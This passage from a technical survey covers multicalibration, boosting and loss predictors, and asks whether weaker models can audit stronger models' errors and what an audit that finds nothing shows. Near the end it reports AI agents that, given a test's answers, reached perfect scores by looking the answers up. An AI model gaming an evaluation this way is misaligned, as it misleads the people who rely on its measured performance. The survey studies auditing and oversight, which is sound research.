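Attaching an auditor then raises the penalty by exactly $\alpha$, so any correction that lowered the loss by more than $\alpha$ would lower the sum of loss and penalty. The network that minimizes this sum therefore has no witness larger than $\sqrt{\alpha}$ among the tests that $k$ nodes can compute. With $k = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the penalty is about 0.0001 per node and the chosen network never has more than 10,200 nodes. Błasiok and colleagues compare the penalty to the cost of running a larger model. However, the penalty may select a small network that is much less accurate than a larger one, because the larger network's extra nodes can raise the penalty by more than they lower the loss.

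### When minimizing the loss is not enough

Some classes of models can't absorb corrections. A standard example is logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed S-shaped curve. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, describe a problem with a single input $x$. Half the cases have outcome 0, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have outcome 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true rate of outcome 1 is therefore 0 when $x$ is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

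No S-shaped curve can match these two jumps. The one with the lowest log loss gives about 0.79 at $x = 0.9$, where the true rate is 0.5, and about 0.83 at $x = 1.1$, where the true rate is 1. An auditor could correct both errors using the prediction alone. Logistic regression could have produced a constant prediction of 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the miscalibrated curve has a lower loss.

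Logistic regression guarantees something weaker. When log loss is at its minimum, the product of the residual and each input averages zero, so an auditor that uses only a weighted sum of the inputs finds nothing. Likewise, if someone retrains only a network's last layer to minimize log loss, no weighted sum of the activations that feed into that layer is a witness. To find a witness, the auditor needs a test that also depends on the prediction, or on the inputs in a more complicated way.

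A more accurate model can have larger errors for some groups than a less accurate one. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) used simulated data with a numerical outcome to compare linear regression with random forests, which average many decision trees. The forests often had lower squared error overall but larger average errors for groups defined by gender and ethnicity. Linear regression had an advantage because its inputs included the group labels, which forces the average residual in each group to zero on the training data. When Ye and Li removed the labels, its group errors grew.

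Even for large networks, the theorem applies only to the best networks of a given size, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent (the usual training method, which improves the weights in small steps) will find one. Błasiok and colleagues also assume unlimited data. With finite data, a network may memorize the training outcomes, and an auditor may then find large errors on new cases even though the training loss is close to zero. Błasiok and colleagues expect the theory to be more relevant to models trained on each example only once, as many large language models are, because the training loss then measures performance on new data. They warn against concluding that minimizing the loss automatically produces fairness.

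*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies a similar argument to language models trained only to predict text. Suppose the answers to which such a model gives 70% probability, counting every wording, are right less than 70% of the time. Shifting some probability away from all wordings of those answers would then lower the model's loss, and long training should already have made such an easy improvement. The network can make this correction only if it can compute, before it begins to answer, how its probability will be divided among the possible answers. The argument is a conjecture about training, and it predicts poor calibration on questions where the network can't compute this. It covers calibration but not multicalibration.

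### One predictor for many losses

Instead of relying on ordinary training, a developer can search for witnesses and correct them directly. Users may care about different losses, and training a separate loss predictor for each would take a lot of computation. Gollakota and colleagues show (Theorem 5.3) how to train one predictor whose estimates of its own loss are nearly as good as those of the best loss predictor in a class $F$, for infinitely many losses at once.

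The theorem covers proper losses with values between 0 and 1 that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the loss never changes by more than the prediction does. Squared loss can change up to twice as fast as the prediction, but half the squared loss qualifies. Each such loss has its own class of tests. However, the slopes $H'$ in these tests never increase as the prediction rises and can't change too abruptly, so weighted sums of about $2/\varepsilon + 1$ fixed functions can approximate all of them to an accuracy of $\varepsilon$.

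The algorithm starts with a prediction of 0.5 for everyone, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose one of the fixed functions $b$ and multiply each residual by $b(p(x))$.
2. Ask a learner to find a function $a$ in $F$ whose average product with the results is large.
3. If the learner finds one, add $\frac{\alpha}{2}\,a\,b$ to the prediction, move any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end, and start again with fresh data.
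4. If it finds nothing for any of the fixed functions, stop.

Each correction reduces the mean squared distance from the true rates by at least $\alpha^2/4$, so the algorithm makes at most $4/\alpha^2$ corrections. When it stops, with high probability, no loss predictor in $F$ has an advantage greater than $16\alpha + 4\varepsilon$ for any of the covered losses. Errors that don't show up under one of these losses show up under another, so the guarantee also covers errors near 0.5.

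Setting $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both to 0.001 can achieve a bound of 0.02. The algorithm then has 2,001 fixed functions to check and may need four million rounds. As with Reconcile, the actual number of rounds is probably much lower.

The procedure depends on the learner in the second step, called a weak agnostic learner. If some function in $F$ has an average product of at least $\alpha$ with the target, the learner must, with high probability, return one whose average product is at least $\alpha/2$. It must do this for any distribution of cases. $F$ must also contain the self-estimates for all the covered losses, and the negative of each of its members.

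*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) gives a more familiar description of such a learner for yes-or-no targets. It shows that finding a function correlated with the outcome is essentially the same as finding a predictor with a lower squared loss than random guessing. If the function's average product with $2y - 1$ is $\beta$, we can use it to lower the squared loss from 0.25 to at most $0.25 - \beta^2/4$. The learner need only do slightly better than chance, but it must do so whenever anything in $F$ could do somewhat better than chance. Gollakota and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume that anyone who hopes to train loss predictors from $F$ has such a learner. In practice, people use regression software, which usually comes with no such guarantee.

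### How much data does this take?

The algorithm in Theorem 5.3 uses a new sample in every round. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* determines, up to logarithmic factors, how much data the best possible algorithms need to train a multicalibrated predictor. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class of tests, which is the largest number of cases that the tests can divide into two groups in every possible way. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the multicalibration error that the developer will accept.

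A developer who can check every test one by one needs about $1/\varepsilon^3 + d/\varepsilon^2$ cases. Checking every test is impossible in practice for large classes, so the developer would use a routine that returns the test that best fits weighted data. An algorithm that accesses the class only through this routine needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases. When $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$, no such algorithm can do substantially better with a reasonable number of calls to the routine. The best earlier methods of this kind needed at least $1/\varepsilon^7$ cases.

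If $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, going through the tests takes about 11 million cases and using the routine takes about a billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the same $\varepsilon$, $1/\varepsilon^7$ is 100 trillion. These are worst-case figures, and an easier problem may need far less data.

Checking someone else's model requires fewer cases but can require more computation. For some classes of tests, even approximating a given predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, so under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can do it. But if the fitting routine is fast, a developer can efficiently train a multicalibrated predictor for these classes. Checking is hard because the test can change sign separately at each prediction value. An auditor can still measure a single test, and may find a witness in a particular case.

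### How quickly does boosting remove the errors?

Practical methods mostly use boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many simple corrections. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) fits a collection of small decision trees to correct an existing model. Each tree can use the model's prediction and which groups on a given list a person belongs to. If running the procedure a second time would lower the squared loss by no more than $s$, the multicalibration error for those groups is at most $\sqrt{s}$, plus an allowance for rounding. For example, if a second run would lower the loss by only 0.0001, the error is at most about 0.01.

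This condition is much easier to check than the one in Błasiok and colleagues' theorem, which depends on the lowest loss of all networks with a given number of nodes, a value nobody can compute. A developer can check this one by running the tree procedure again and measuring the improvement on new data. Jin and colleagues found very small improvements on all their datasets. But the result applies only to the listed groups, and ordinary loss minimization without the correction step was often not enough in their experiments.

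Other methods repeat the correction many times, giving the trees the latest predictions in each round. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove that the smallest multicalibration error reached on the training data within $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, if each round fits its corrections accurately enough. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the bound.

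The guarantee for new cases is much weaker. For log loss, and under further conditions on the corrections, it is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\text{number of available corrections}}{\text{number of cases}}\right)^{1/6},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. With a million cases per available correction, this expression is 0.1, and bringing it down to 0.01 would take a trillion. Haimovich and colleagues do not claim that the exponent is the best possible. To reach this rate, the number of rounds should grow only with the cube root of the number of cases per correction, because too many rounds fit noise in the training data.

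Stopping early also mattered in their experiments on five datasets. Error on the training data kept falling, but error on new cases typically fell and then rose. With the standard method, error on new cases was lowest within two rounds for the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and around the sixth round for the two with more than 20,000. On the smaller datasets, continuing raised the error by up to about a third. A developer who kept boosting until the training data contained no witnesses could therefore leave an auditor more to find on new cases.

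Ye and Li show that, under their conditions, boosting with unlimited data converges to the predictor with the lowest loss among all those reachable by adding weighted sums of the available tests to the initial model. That predictor has no witness among those sums, which can form a much richer class than the original tests. For example, boosting with one small tree per round eventually removes errors that only a large collection of trees could detect. After $B$ rounds, the loss exceeds its limit by at most a constant divided by $B$. The constant depends on how good the search is. If every round finds a test with only a tenth of the best available correlation, the bound is a hundred times larger than with a perfect search.

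## Do weaker models find stronger models' errors in experiments?

In a few experiments, weaker models have found errors in stronger ones, mostly where the stronger model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Many studies of error prediction don't compare the weaker model's predictions with the stronger model's own estimate of its errors. Without that comparison, the weaker model may score well just by using the stronger model's confidence. For example, a weaker model that predicts high losses on forecasts of 0.5 and low losses on forecasts of 0.99 will usually be right without having found any errors.

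### Loss predictors on tabular data

Gollakota and colleagues tested their theorem on two public datasets, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They trained six kinds of model to predict the outcomes: naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks with three hidden layers. They then trained four kinds of loss predictor to forecast each model's squared loss from its input and prediction: a decision tree, support vector regression, another three-layer neural network and XGBoost, a popular program for boosting trees.

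To measure multicalibration error, they used 13 groups of customers in the first dataset and 15 in the second, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. Within each group they computed a smoothed calibration error, which compares predictions with the average outcome among cases that received similar predictions. The model's multicalibration error was the largest of these values.

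All four kinds of loss predictor had a larger advantage over models with larger multicalibration errors. A neural network loss predictor also had a larger advantage over naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees in the groups where those models were worse calibrated. The advantage over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks was negligible, even within individual groups.

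The theory predicts such a correlation, since the best possible advantage is a weighted average of squared errors. The experiments also show that ordinary regression software can find these errors. They don't show how many of the errors were specific to groups, because naive Bayes and support vector machines tend to be miscalibrated overall, and an auditor that sees only the prediction can detect that. Running the same loss predictors after an ordinary recalibration would have isolated the errors that can be detected only from other features.

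In many of the pairings, the auditor was the more powerful model. XGBoost can represent much more complicated patterns than naive Bayes, so its success in auditing naive Bayes is no evidence about weaker auditors. The auditor was most clearly weaker when a single decision tree audited a random forest or a neural network, but these were among the well-calibrated models in whose predictions auditors found little. The auditor's weakness probably wasn't the main reason, because a neural network also found almost nothing when it audited logistic regression. On these two datasets, a well-calibrated model seems to make few errors that any auditor could predict from the same inputs. A weaker auditor should have its best chance when it has outside information, but none of the loss predictors had any.

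### Which trained models need repair?

These experiments follow the design of *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), in which Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested repair methods on many datasets and kinds of model. They found that models with good overall calibration tended to be fairly well multicalibrated already. Repair mostly helped models that started out badly calibrated, along with some large vision and language models.

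Repair also requires a developer to hold back data that could have gone into training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites a finding that, on some benchmarks, ordinary calibration methods led to better multicalibration than splitting the data between training and a separate repair step. One of these methods, isotonic regression, adjusts predictions to match observed rates without changing their order.

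However, Jin and colleagues later found that ordinary loss minimization often left errors in the groups they checked. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tested models trained on weak labels, which give only partial or indirect information about the outcome. These models typically started with larger multicalibration errors than models trained on correct labels, so they had more to gain from repair. Repair using only weak labels could also improve the models trained on correct labels.

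### Predicting a larger model's confidence

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked whether a small model's activations could be used to predict when a larger model would be more certain about the next token. For example, the text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small model may be uncertain about both, but a model that knows more geography should be uncertain only about the second.

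In one experiment, probes used the activations of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict whether the 65-billion-parameter version would put almost all its probability on one next token. On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, the probes reached an AUC above 0.9. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on Wikipedia still scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as computer code.

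The two models tend to be uncertain about the same tokens, so a probe could do well just by reading off the small model's uncertainty. To rule this out, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes on tokens for which that uncertainty fell within a narrow range. They also kept only tokens for which the larger model was either nearly certain or about as uncertain as the small one, which makes the task easier than it would be on ordinary text.

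These probes predict the entropy of the larger model's prediction, not the larger model's errors. Under log loss, that entropy is exactly the larger model's self-estimate, so a probe that predicted it perfectly would have an advantage of zero. If the larger model gave 99% to the wrong country, a perfect probe would predict low entropy and be scored as correct. The probes do detect where the small model lacks knowledge that the larger one probably has.

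### Predicting a larger language model's mistakes

The best evidence that a smaller language model can predict a larger one's mistakes comes from Xiao and colleagues, who trained a small auditor on eight models' graded answers. For each new question, the auditor saw the model's name and full answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. On about 3,500 exam questions, they compared this estimate with the larger model's own confidence, measured as the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was right.

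| | Llama3-70B's own confidence | Auditor on Llama3-70B | Qwen3-32B's own confidence | Auditor on Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging answers | 79.8% | 82.2% | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.584 | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.877 |

Llama3-70B's own confidence was a very weak baseline, so the result for that model is less impressive than it looks. The confidence had an AUC of 0.584, which means it barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Llama3-70B answered about 78% of the exam questions correctly, so an auditor that called every answer correct would have been right almost as often as one that relied on Llama's confidence.

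Qwen3-32B is a harder test because its own confidence was informative and the auditor had never been given its graded answers. The auditor was better calibrated than Qwen3-32B's own confidence, but its AUC was only 0.016 higher and its accuracy was almost the same. Some of the difference in AUC could be chance. The auditor didn't receive Qwen3-32B's confidence as an input, and combining the two might have worked better than either alone.

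The auditor was about 7 percentage points more accurate when it saw which option the model had chosen than when it saw only the question, because it could use its own knowledge to judge the choice. Seeing the answer's full wording helped further. When Xiao and colleagues hid the model's name, the accuracy of a version that saw only the chosen option fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. Training mattered more than size in predicting the errors of Gemma3-27B. The trained auditor had an AUC of 0.865, while the larger Qwen3-32B, prompted with five similar graded examples, reached 0.796.

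The auditor trained on the exam questions ranked answers to trivia questions about as well as an auditor trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031. An auditor can therefore apply much of what it has learned to a new task, but someone still needs graded answers from that task to turn its scores into probabilities.

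Ashuach and colleagues worked mainly with models of similar size, but they report the same overall pattern after adding a 32-billion-parameter model. Weaker and stronger models find some of the same inputs difficult, which gives a weaker auditor a useful signal, but the strong model's confidence may already contain that information.

Recent models still tend to be overconfident, which leaves room for simple auditors. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of four multiple-choice options. Their confidences, which should add up to 100%, added up to roughly 198% to 315% when the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, and 135% to 243% when it presented the option as a user's answer. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of completing a computer task before starting it. On one benchmark,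 the frontier model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

Subtracting 0.13 from each of GLM-5.2's estimates would lower its average squared loss by about 0.13², or 0.017, and an auditor could do this without knowing anything about the tasks. If a study reports only that an auditor beat a model's confidence, the auditor may have done no more than correct the model's average overconfidence. Comparing the auditor with recalibrated confidence would show whether it did more, and comparing AUCs also helps.

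A record of past results can also help small models predict the quality of their own answers. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to predict, before answering, whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The smaller models typically did no better than random guessing. Giving each model a report card with its most common grade on each of five datasets improved prediction accuracy by up to 55% on average across the datasets, and fine-tuning improved it by up to 52%. A model can achieve the gain from report cards by recognizing the dataset and repeating the grade on the card, so the gain may not involve any knowledge of individual questions.

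A model that is good at a task isn't necessarily good at finding errors in it. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models incorrect solutions to math problems and asked them to find the first wrong step. Whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it found the error. On school problems, Llama3.1-405B found 49.9% of the errors without a reference solution and the much smaller Llama3.1-70B found 49.1%, while random guessing would find 18.3%. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained specifically to solve math problems, found 45.0%. These models are old, and they were told that every solution contained an error. The study still suggests that an auditor's record at finding errors is a better guide to how well it will find new ones than its record at solving problems.

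### Deciding when not to answer

People can use an error predictor to decide which questions a model should leave unanswered. A selective classifier answers only when some score, usually its own confidence, is above a threshold. Its coverage $c$ is the share of questions it answers. Suppose the model would be right on a share $a$ of all questions. A perfect selective classifier would answer those questions first, so its accuracy would be 100% up to a coverage of $a$ and $a/c$ beyond that. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance from this ideal the selective classification gap.

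In the two-group example, the strong model gives everyone 0.7 and so always answers "yes". It is right for 90% of group A and 50% of group B, or 70% overall. If it must answer only half of the questions, perfect selection would give an accuracy of 100%. The model's confidence is the same for everyone, so it can only choose at random, and its accuracy stays at 70%. An auditor that distinguishes the groups would select only group A, for an accuracy of 90%. Better ranking can therefore recover 20 of the 30 points between the model's selection and perfect selection, and the other 10 are due to noise in group A's outcomes.

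The best possible advantage under 0–1 loss limits how much accuracy bad ranking can cost. Let $s$ be the model's confidence in its answer, and let $r$ be the share of correct answers among cases with the same features. The difference between $r$ and $s$ is the error that the auditor could correct, and its mean square is the best advantage, $\mathrm{adv}$. Let $S$ be the set of questions the model answers and $S^*$ the set with the highest values of $r$, both with coverage $c$. The model chose $S$ to have the highest confidence, so the average of $s$ can't be higher on $S^*$. The accuracy lost to bad ranking is then

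$$E[r \mid S^*] - E[r \mid S] \le \frac{1}{c}\,E\big[\,|r-s|\cdot \mathbf 1(\text{in exactly one set})\,\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{adv}}{c}}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that at most a fraction $2c$ of cases can be in exactly one of the sets. If no auditor with these features could have an advantage above 0.0001, a model that answers half the questions loses at most 2 percentage points through bad ranking.

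Rabanser and Papernot state the bound as $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{adv}}$, without dividing by $c$, which can fail at low coverage. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.71 to 1% of cases, whose true rate is 0.5; 0.70 to another 1%, whose true rate is 0.9; and a correct 0.6 to the rest. If it answers only its most confident 1%, its accuracy is 50% instead of the possible 90%, a loss of 40 points. The best advantage is 0.00084, so their bound allows a loss of only 4 points, while the version with $c$ allows 41.

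A loss predictor's advantage doesn't always mean that the model could abstain better. The forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time gives a loss predictor an advantage of 0.04, but replacing the implied confidence of 100% with 80% doesn't help choose which questions to skip. Similarly, Rabanser and Papernot point out that if recalibration preserves the order of the confidence scores, the classifier answers the same questions at each level of coverage. In their experiments on images, a standard form of recalibration made confidence much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap because the average ranks images differently.

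They also trained small networks to predict the errors of larger image classifiers from the classifiers' activations. As training went on, the small networks' advantage over the confidence of ordinary classifiers stayed about the same on a dataset with ten kinds of object, but grew on datasets with 100 kinds of object and 196 kinds of car. It also grew for recalibrated classifiers, which suggests that the small networks were detecting more than general overconfidence. The advantage changed little on any dataset against averages of five networks. Rabanser and Papernot's data don't support their conclusion that a classifier is effectively perfect whenever the small network can't improve on its confidence. They plotted only the change in advantage since the start of training, so a flat line may hide an advantage that was there from the beginning. Even if the advantage were truly zero, the part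 of the gap due to noise would remain.

A better error predictor can let a language model answer many more questions at the same error rate. With errors capped at 5% of the answers given, Xiao and colleagues' auditor allowed 30.0% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama3-70B's own confidence did, and 10.8% more than an auditor trained only on Llama's graded answers. The first gain is again partly due to how poorly Llama's confidence predicts its errors.

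A model's confidence is harder to interpret when a question has more than one right answer. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer could be "dyslexia" or "anagram", and a model that divides its probability between them looks uncertain though either is correct. They tested six measures of uncertainty on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On clear questions, the error rate rose with uncertainty, but on ambiguous ones it was similar at all levels of uncertainty. Adding information about ambiguity, which helps identify when low confidence is misleading, improved error prediction by more than 10 points for some measures, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect.

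### Passing inputs to a better model

A cheap model can pass a hard question to a better, more expensive one instead of leaving it unanswered. The model under audit is now the cheap one, and a part of the system called the router decides which questions to pass on. Sending the questions with the highest expected loss wastes money if the loss is due to noise.

In *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026) divide the weaker model's loss into an irreducible part, which even a forecaster who knew the true rate would incur, and a reducible remainder. For squared loss, the irreducible part is the noise in the outcome, and the reducible part is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true rate. In the two-group example, a router based on total loss would send group B to the stronger model first, although a forecaster who knew the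 true rate would reduce the loss equally in both groups.

Suppose that passing on a question costs $\alpha$ and leaving it unanswered costs $\beta$. The router has three options:

| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Use the cheap model's prediction | irreducible loss + reducible loss |
| Pass to the better model | irreducible loss + $\alpha$ |
| Leave unanswered | $\beta$ |

Passing a question to the stronger model is better than using the weaker model only if the reducible loss is greater than $\alpha$. The irreducible loss cancels out of that comparison, but it does affect whether to abstain.

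When a router's only input is the weaker model's prediction, one outcome per case isn't enough to separate the reducible loss from the rest. Suppose the weaker model predicts 0.5 for everyone. In one population every true rate is 0.5, and in another half are 0.9 and half are 0.1. In both populations, half of the outcomes are 1 and the expected squared loss is 0.25. But if two people label each case independently, their labels will agree 50% of the time in the first population and 82% of the time in the second. If $q$ is a case's true rate, the average product of the two labels equals the average of $q^2$, which is 0.25 in the first population and 0.41 in the second. Subtracting 0.5² gives reducible losses of 0 and 0.16.

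Peale and colleagues use such repeated labels to build a higher-order predictor, which gives a distribution over possible true rates instead of a single probability. For the second population, it would report that half of the cases have a rate of 0.9 and half 0.1. The predictor is higher-order calibrated if the true rates among all cases with the same report follow the reported distribution. Their method sorts cases into bins by the cheap model's most likely answer and its confidence, then records how the average label varies within each bin. The router uses these records to estimate the reducible and irreducible loss and picks the cheapest action for the whole bin.

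They prove that if the reported distributions are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the router's expected cost is at most $B\varepsilon$ higher than that of the best router that uses only the cheap model's predictions, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. The guarantee covers all proper losses and all values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at once, and the cheap model doesn't have to be calibrated. However, a router that also used the input might do much better, because it could treat cases with the same prediction differently.

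Treating the average of a few labels as the true rate for a case underestimates the noise. With $k$ labels, the estimated noise is on average $1 - 1/k$ times the true noise, so with two labels, half of the noise in a series of coin tosses appears reducible. Peale and colleagues recommend a correction for small $k$. One of their datasets had about 47 labels per image, so the error there is only about 2%.

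On synthetic data, their router clearly outperformed one based on total uncertainty. On three real datasets of images and sentence pairs, it did much better than the simpler router when the weaker model was miscalibrated, but most of the gain disappeared after recalibration. In these datasets, most cases with high total loss also had high irreducible loss, and vice versa, so separating the two hardly changed the ranking. Separating them still helped when the router could also abstain.

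An XGBoost model trained directly on the reducible loss sometimes outperformed the paper's method, but on one dataset its performance fell when the loss changed. In all of these experiments, the stronger model was a stand-in that always gave the distribution of human labels. A real model makes errors, so a router has to estimate how much that particular model would improve the result.

A small language model's confidence can be almost useless for identifying the errors that a larger model would correct. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tested this with models from the same family and found an average AUC of 0.705 on one multilingual benchmark, 0.612 on another and only 0.510 on a third, MMLU-ProX-Lite. On the third, the larger models corrected 15% to 18% of all answers, so there were many corrections to predict. Of the fifth of answers in which the small models were most confident,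 63% to 86% were wrong, and the larger models corrected only 16% to 22% of those errors. A probe like those of Ahdritz and colleagues might help, because it predicts where the larger model would be more certain.

A small model can be good at recognizing its own errors even when a larger model would be only slightly more accurate. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested models on grading students' work. Claude Haiku's confidence separated its right and wrong grades with an AUC of 0.857. But Haiku was right 91.7% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 92.9%, so passing every case to Opus would have raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Gemini Lite had more room for improvement, with an accuracy of 89.5%, but it reported nearly the same confidence for every grade, and its AUC was 0.678.

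## If an audit finds nothing, what has it shown?

In Gollakota and colleagues' experiments, loss predictors had almost no advantage over logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. Those models' predictions could still have been far from the true rates. An audit that finds nothing shows only that its tests detected no large average error in the population that supplied the data, given the number of outcomes available.

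### Errors that the tests can't pick out

Roth and colleagues describe two worlds in which the only input is the date. In the first, the chance of rain is 0.5 every day. In the second, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's true rate is already 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.5 is right in the first world and off by 0.5 every day in the second.

The weather records look alike in both worlds, so nobody can tell from past outcomes which one they live in, however much computing power they have. Repeated observations of the same case could separate error from noise, but each day happens only once. Predicting the loss wouldn't help either, because a forecast of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25 whatever the outcome. Only someone with information about God's choices could do better. Roth and colleagues point out that if such a forecaster had a lower squared loss on new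 days, we would have to admit that the 0.5 forecast was wrong.

A model can therefore pass an audit if its probabilities imitate the outcomes well enough. Suppose you replace each real outcome $y$ with a simulated one that equals 1 with probability $p(x)$. The average product of a test $c$ with the outcome is $E[c\,y]$ for the real outcomes and $E[c\,p(x)]$ for the simulated ones. The difference is $E[c\,(y-p(x))]$, so if no test in the class is a witness, none can distinguish the real outcomes from the simulated ones. Dwork and colleagues prove that a method for achieving either multicalibration or this kind of indistinguishability can also achieve the other, after adjusting the tests and the tolerance.

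Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) notes that a constant prediction of the average outcome is approximately multicalibrated even for a very large number of randomly selected groups. Suppose an auditor in the second rain world tries a million random groups on a million days, with each test equal to +1 inside the group and −1 outside it. The largest witness would be only about 0.0025, although every forecast is off by 0.5. An auditor that shares the strong model's mistakes will also miss them, as when two models agree on a wrong answer.

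Passing a test of calibration alone is especially weak evidence. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a developer can pass by estimating the overall rate and predicting it for everyone. Keeping the error below a tolerance of 0.01 this way takes about 10,000 cases. Multicalibration takes about a million in the worst case, if the number of groups can grow as the tolerance shrinks.

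Multicalibration does guarantee that the model is about as accurate as certain other models. Let $h$ be another model whose predictions lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that $h - p$ is one of the tests. Then

$$E[(y-p)^2] - E[(y-h)^2] = 2E[(h-p)(y-p)] - E[(h-p)^2] \le 2\alpha,$$

so $h$ can't have a squared loss more than $2\alpha$ below the strong model's. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove a sharper version for classes that contain $ah + b$ whenever they contain $h$, for any constants $a$ and $b$. A model is exactly multicalibrated for such a class if and only if no member of the class has a lower squared loss, even among cases that share a single prediction. The strong model is then also at least as good as a patchwork that uses one member of the class where the strong model predicts 0.3 and another where it predicts 0.8.

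Multicalibration implies the lowest possible loss if the class of models meets a certain condition. Roughly, whenever the true rate varies within a set of cases, some model in the class must predict those cases better than the best constant does. The random groups in the second rain world fail this condition. An auditor can't confirm that it holds, because that would require knowing the true rates.

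### Errors that are too small for the data

Suppose the strong model predicts 0.70 for a group whose true rate is 0.71. With $n$ labelled cases from the group, the standard error of the average outcome is about $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/n}$. The gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors when

$$n = \frac{4 \times 0.21}{0.01^2} = 8{,}400.$$

Even with 8,400 cases, an auditor who requires a gap of two standard errors will miss the error about half the time, because the observed rate is as likely to fall below 0.71 as above it. The auditor needs about 17,000 cases for an 80% chance of catching it.

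| True rate, if the prediction is 0.70 | Cases for a gap of two standard errors | Cases for an 80% chance of detection | Two standard errors, if the group is 1% of a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 21 | 35 | 2,100 |
| 0.80 | 84 | 160 | 8,400 |
| 0.75 | 336 | 660 | 33,600 |
| 0.71 | 8,400 | 17,000 | 840,000 |

Roth and colleagues build this limit into their standard for a model. For a group that makes up a share $\mu$ of the population, they allow the squared gap between the average prediction and the average outcome to be as large as $\alpha/\mu$. If $\alpha$ is 0.0001, the average prediction can be off by 1.4 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, 10 points for a group of 1%, and 32 points for a group of 0.1%.

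Noise can also make a good model look bad, especially if the auditor searches through many tests. Suppose a prediction of 0.7 is exactly right for everyone, and an auditor with 1,000 cases tries 1,000 unrelated tests with values of +1 and −1. Each average has a standard error of about 0.0145. By chance, about 46 of the averages will be more than two standard errors from zero, and the largest will typically be about 0.05. That test only fit the noise in this sample, so its average on 1,000 new cases will be zero, give or take 0.0145. The auditor therefore needs new cases to confirm a witness. Alternatively, the auditor could require about four standard errors for every test in the original search, but detecting the gap between 0.70 and 0.71 would then take about 34,000 cases instead of 8,400.

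In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used simulated cases whose true rates they knew to estimate multicalibration error for 53 groups in a peer-review task and 45 in a credit-risk task. Even the true probabilities had a positive estimated error at every sample size, although it shrank as the samples grew. An auditor can estimate the error to expect from chance by simulating outcomes from the model's own probabilities and repeating the search on them. If the real outcomes produce no larger witness than most of the simulations do, the audit has found nothing.

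A search may also miss a witness in its class. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* gives a fast way to estimate the multicalibration error of someone else's model, using a routine that finds the best-fitting test. For a model with 100 distinct predictions, the method needs fewer than 400 calls to the routine, but its estimate can be too low by a factor of 10. If the estimate is zero and the sampling error is at most 0.001, the true error could still be 0.01. An exhaustive version avoids this problem but takes $2^{100}$ calls.

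The outcomes must also be new to the strong model. Dai and colleagues had AI agents write prediction programs for a test and gave the agents access to its answers. The programs could reach perfect accuracy, often by looking up the answers. An audit that used the same answers would have found no errors in those programs. But their average accuracy, measured against the true probabilities, was below the best that the visible information allowed.

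### Errors that appear in a new population

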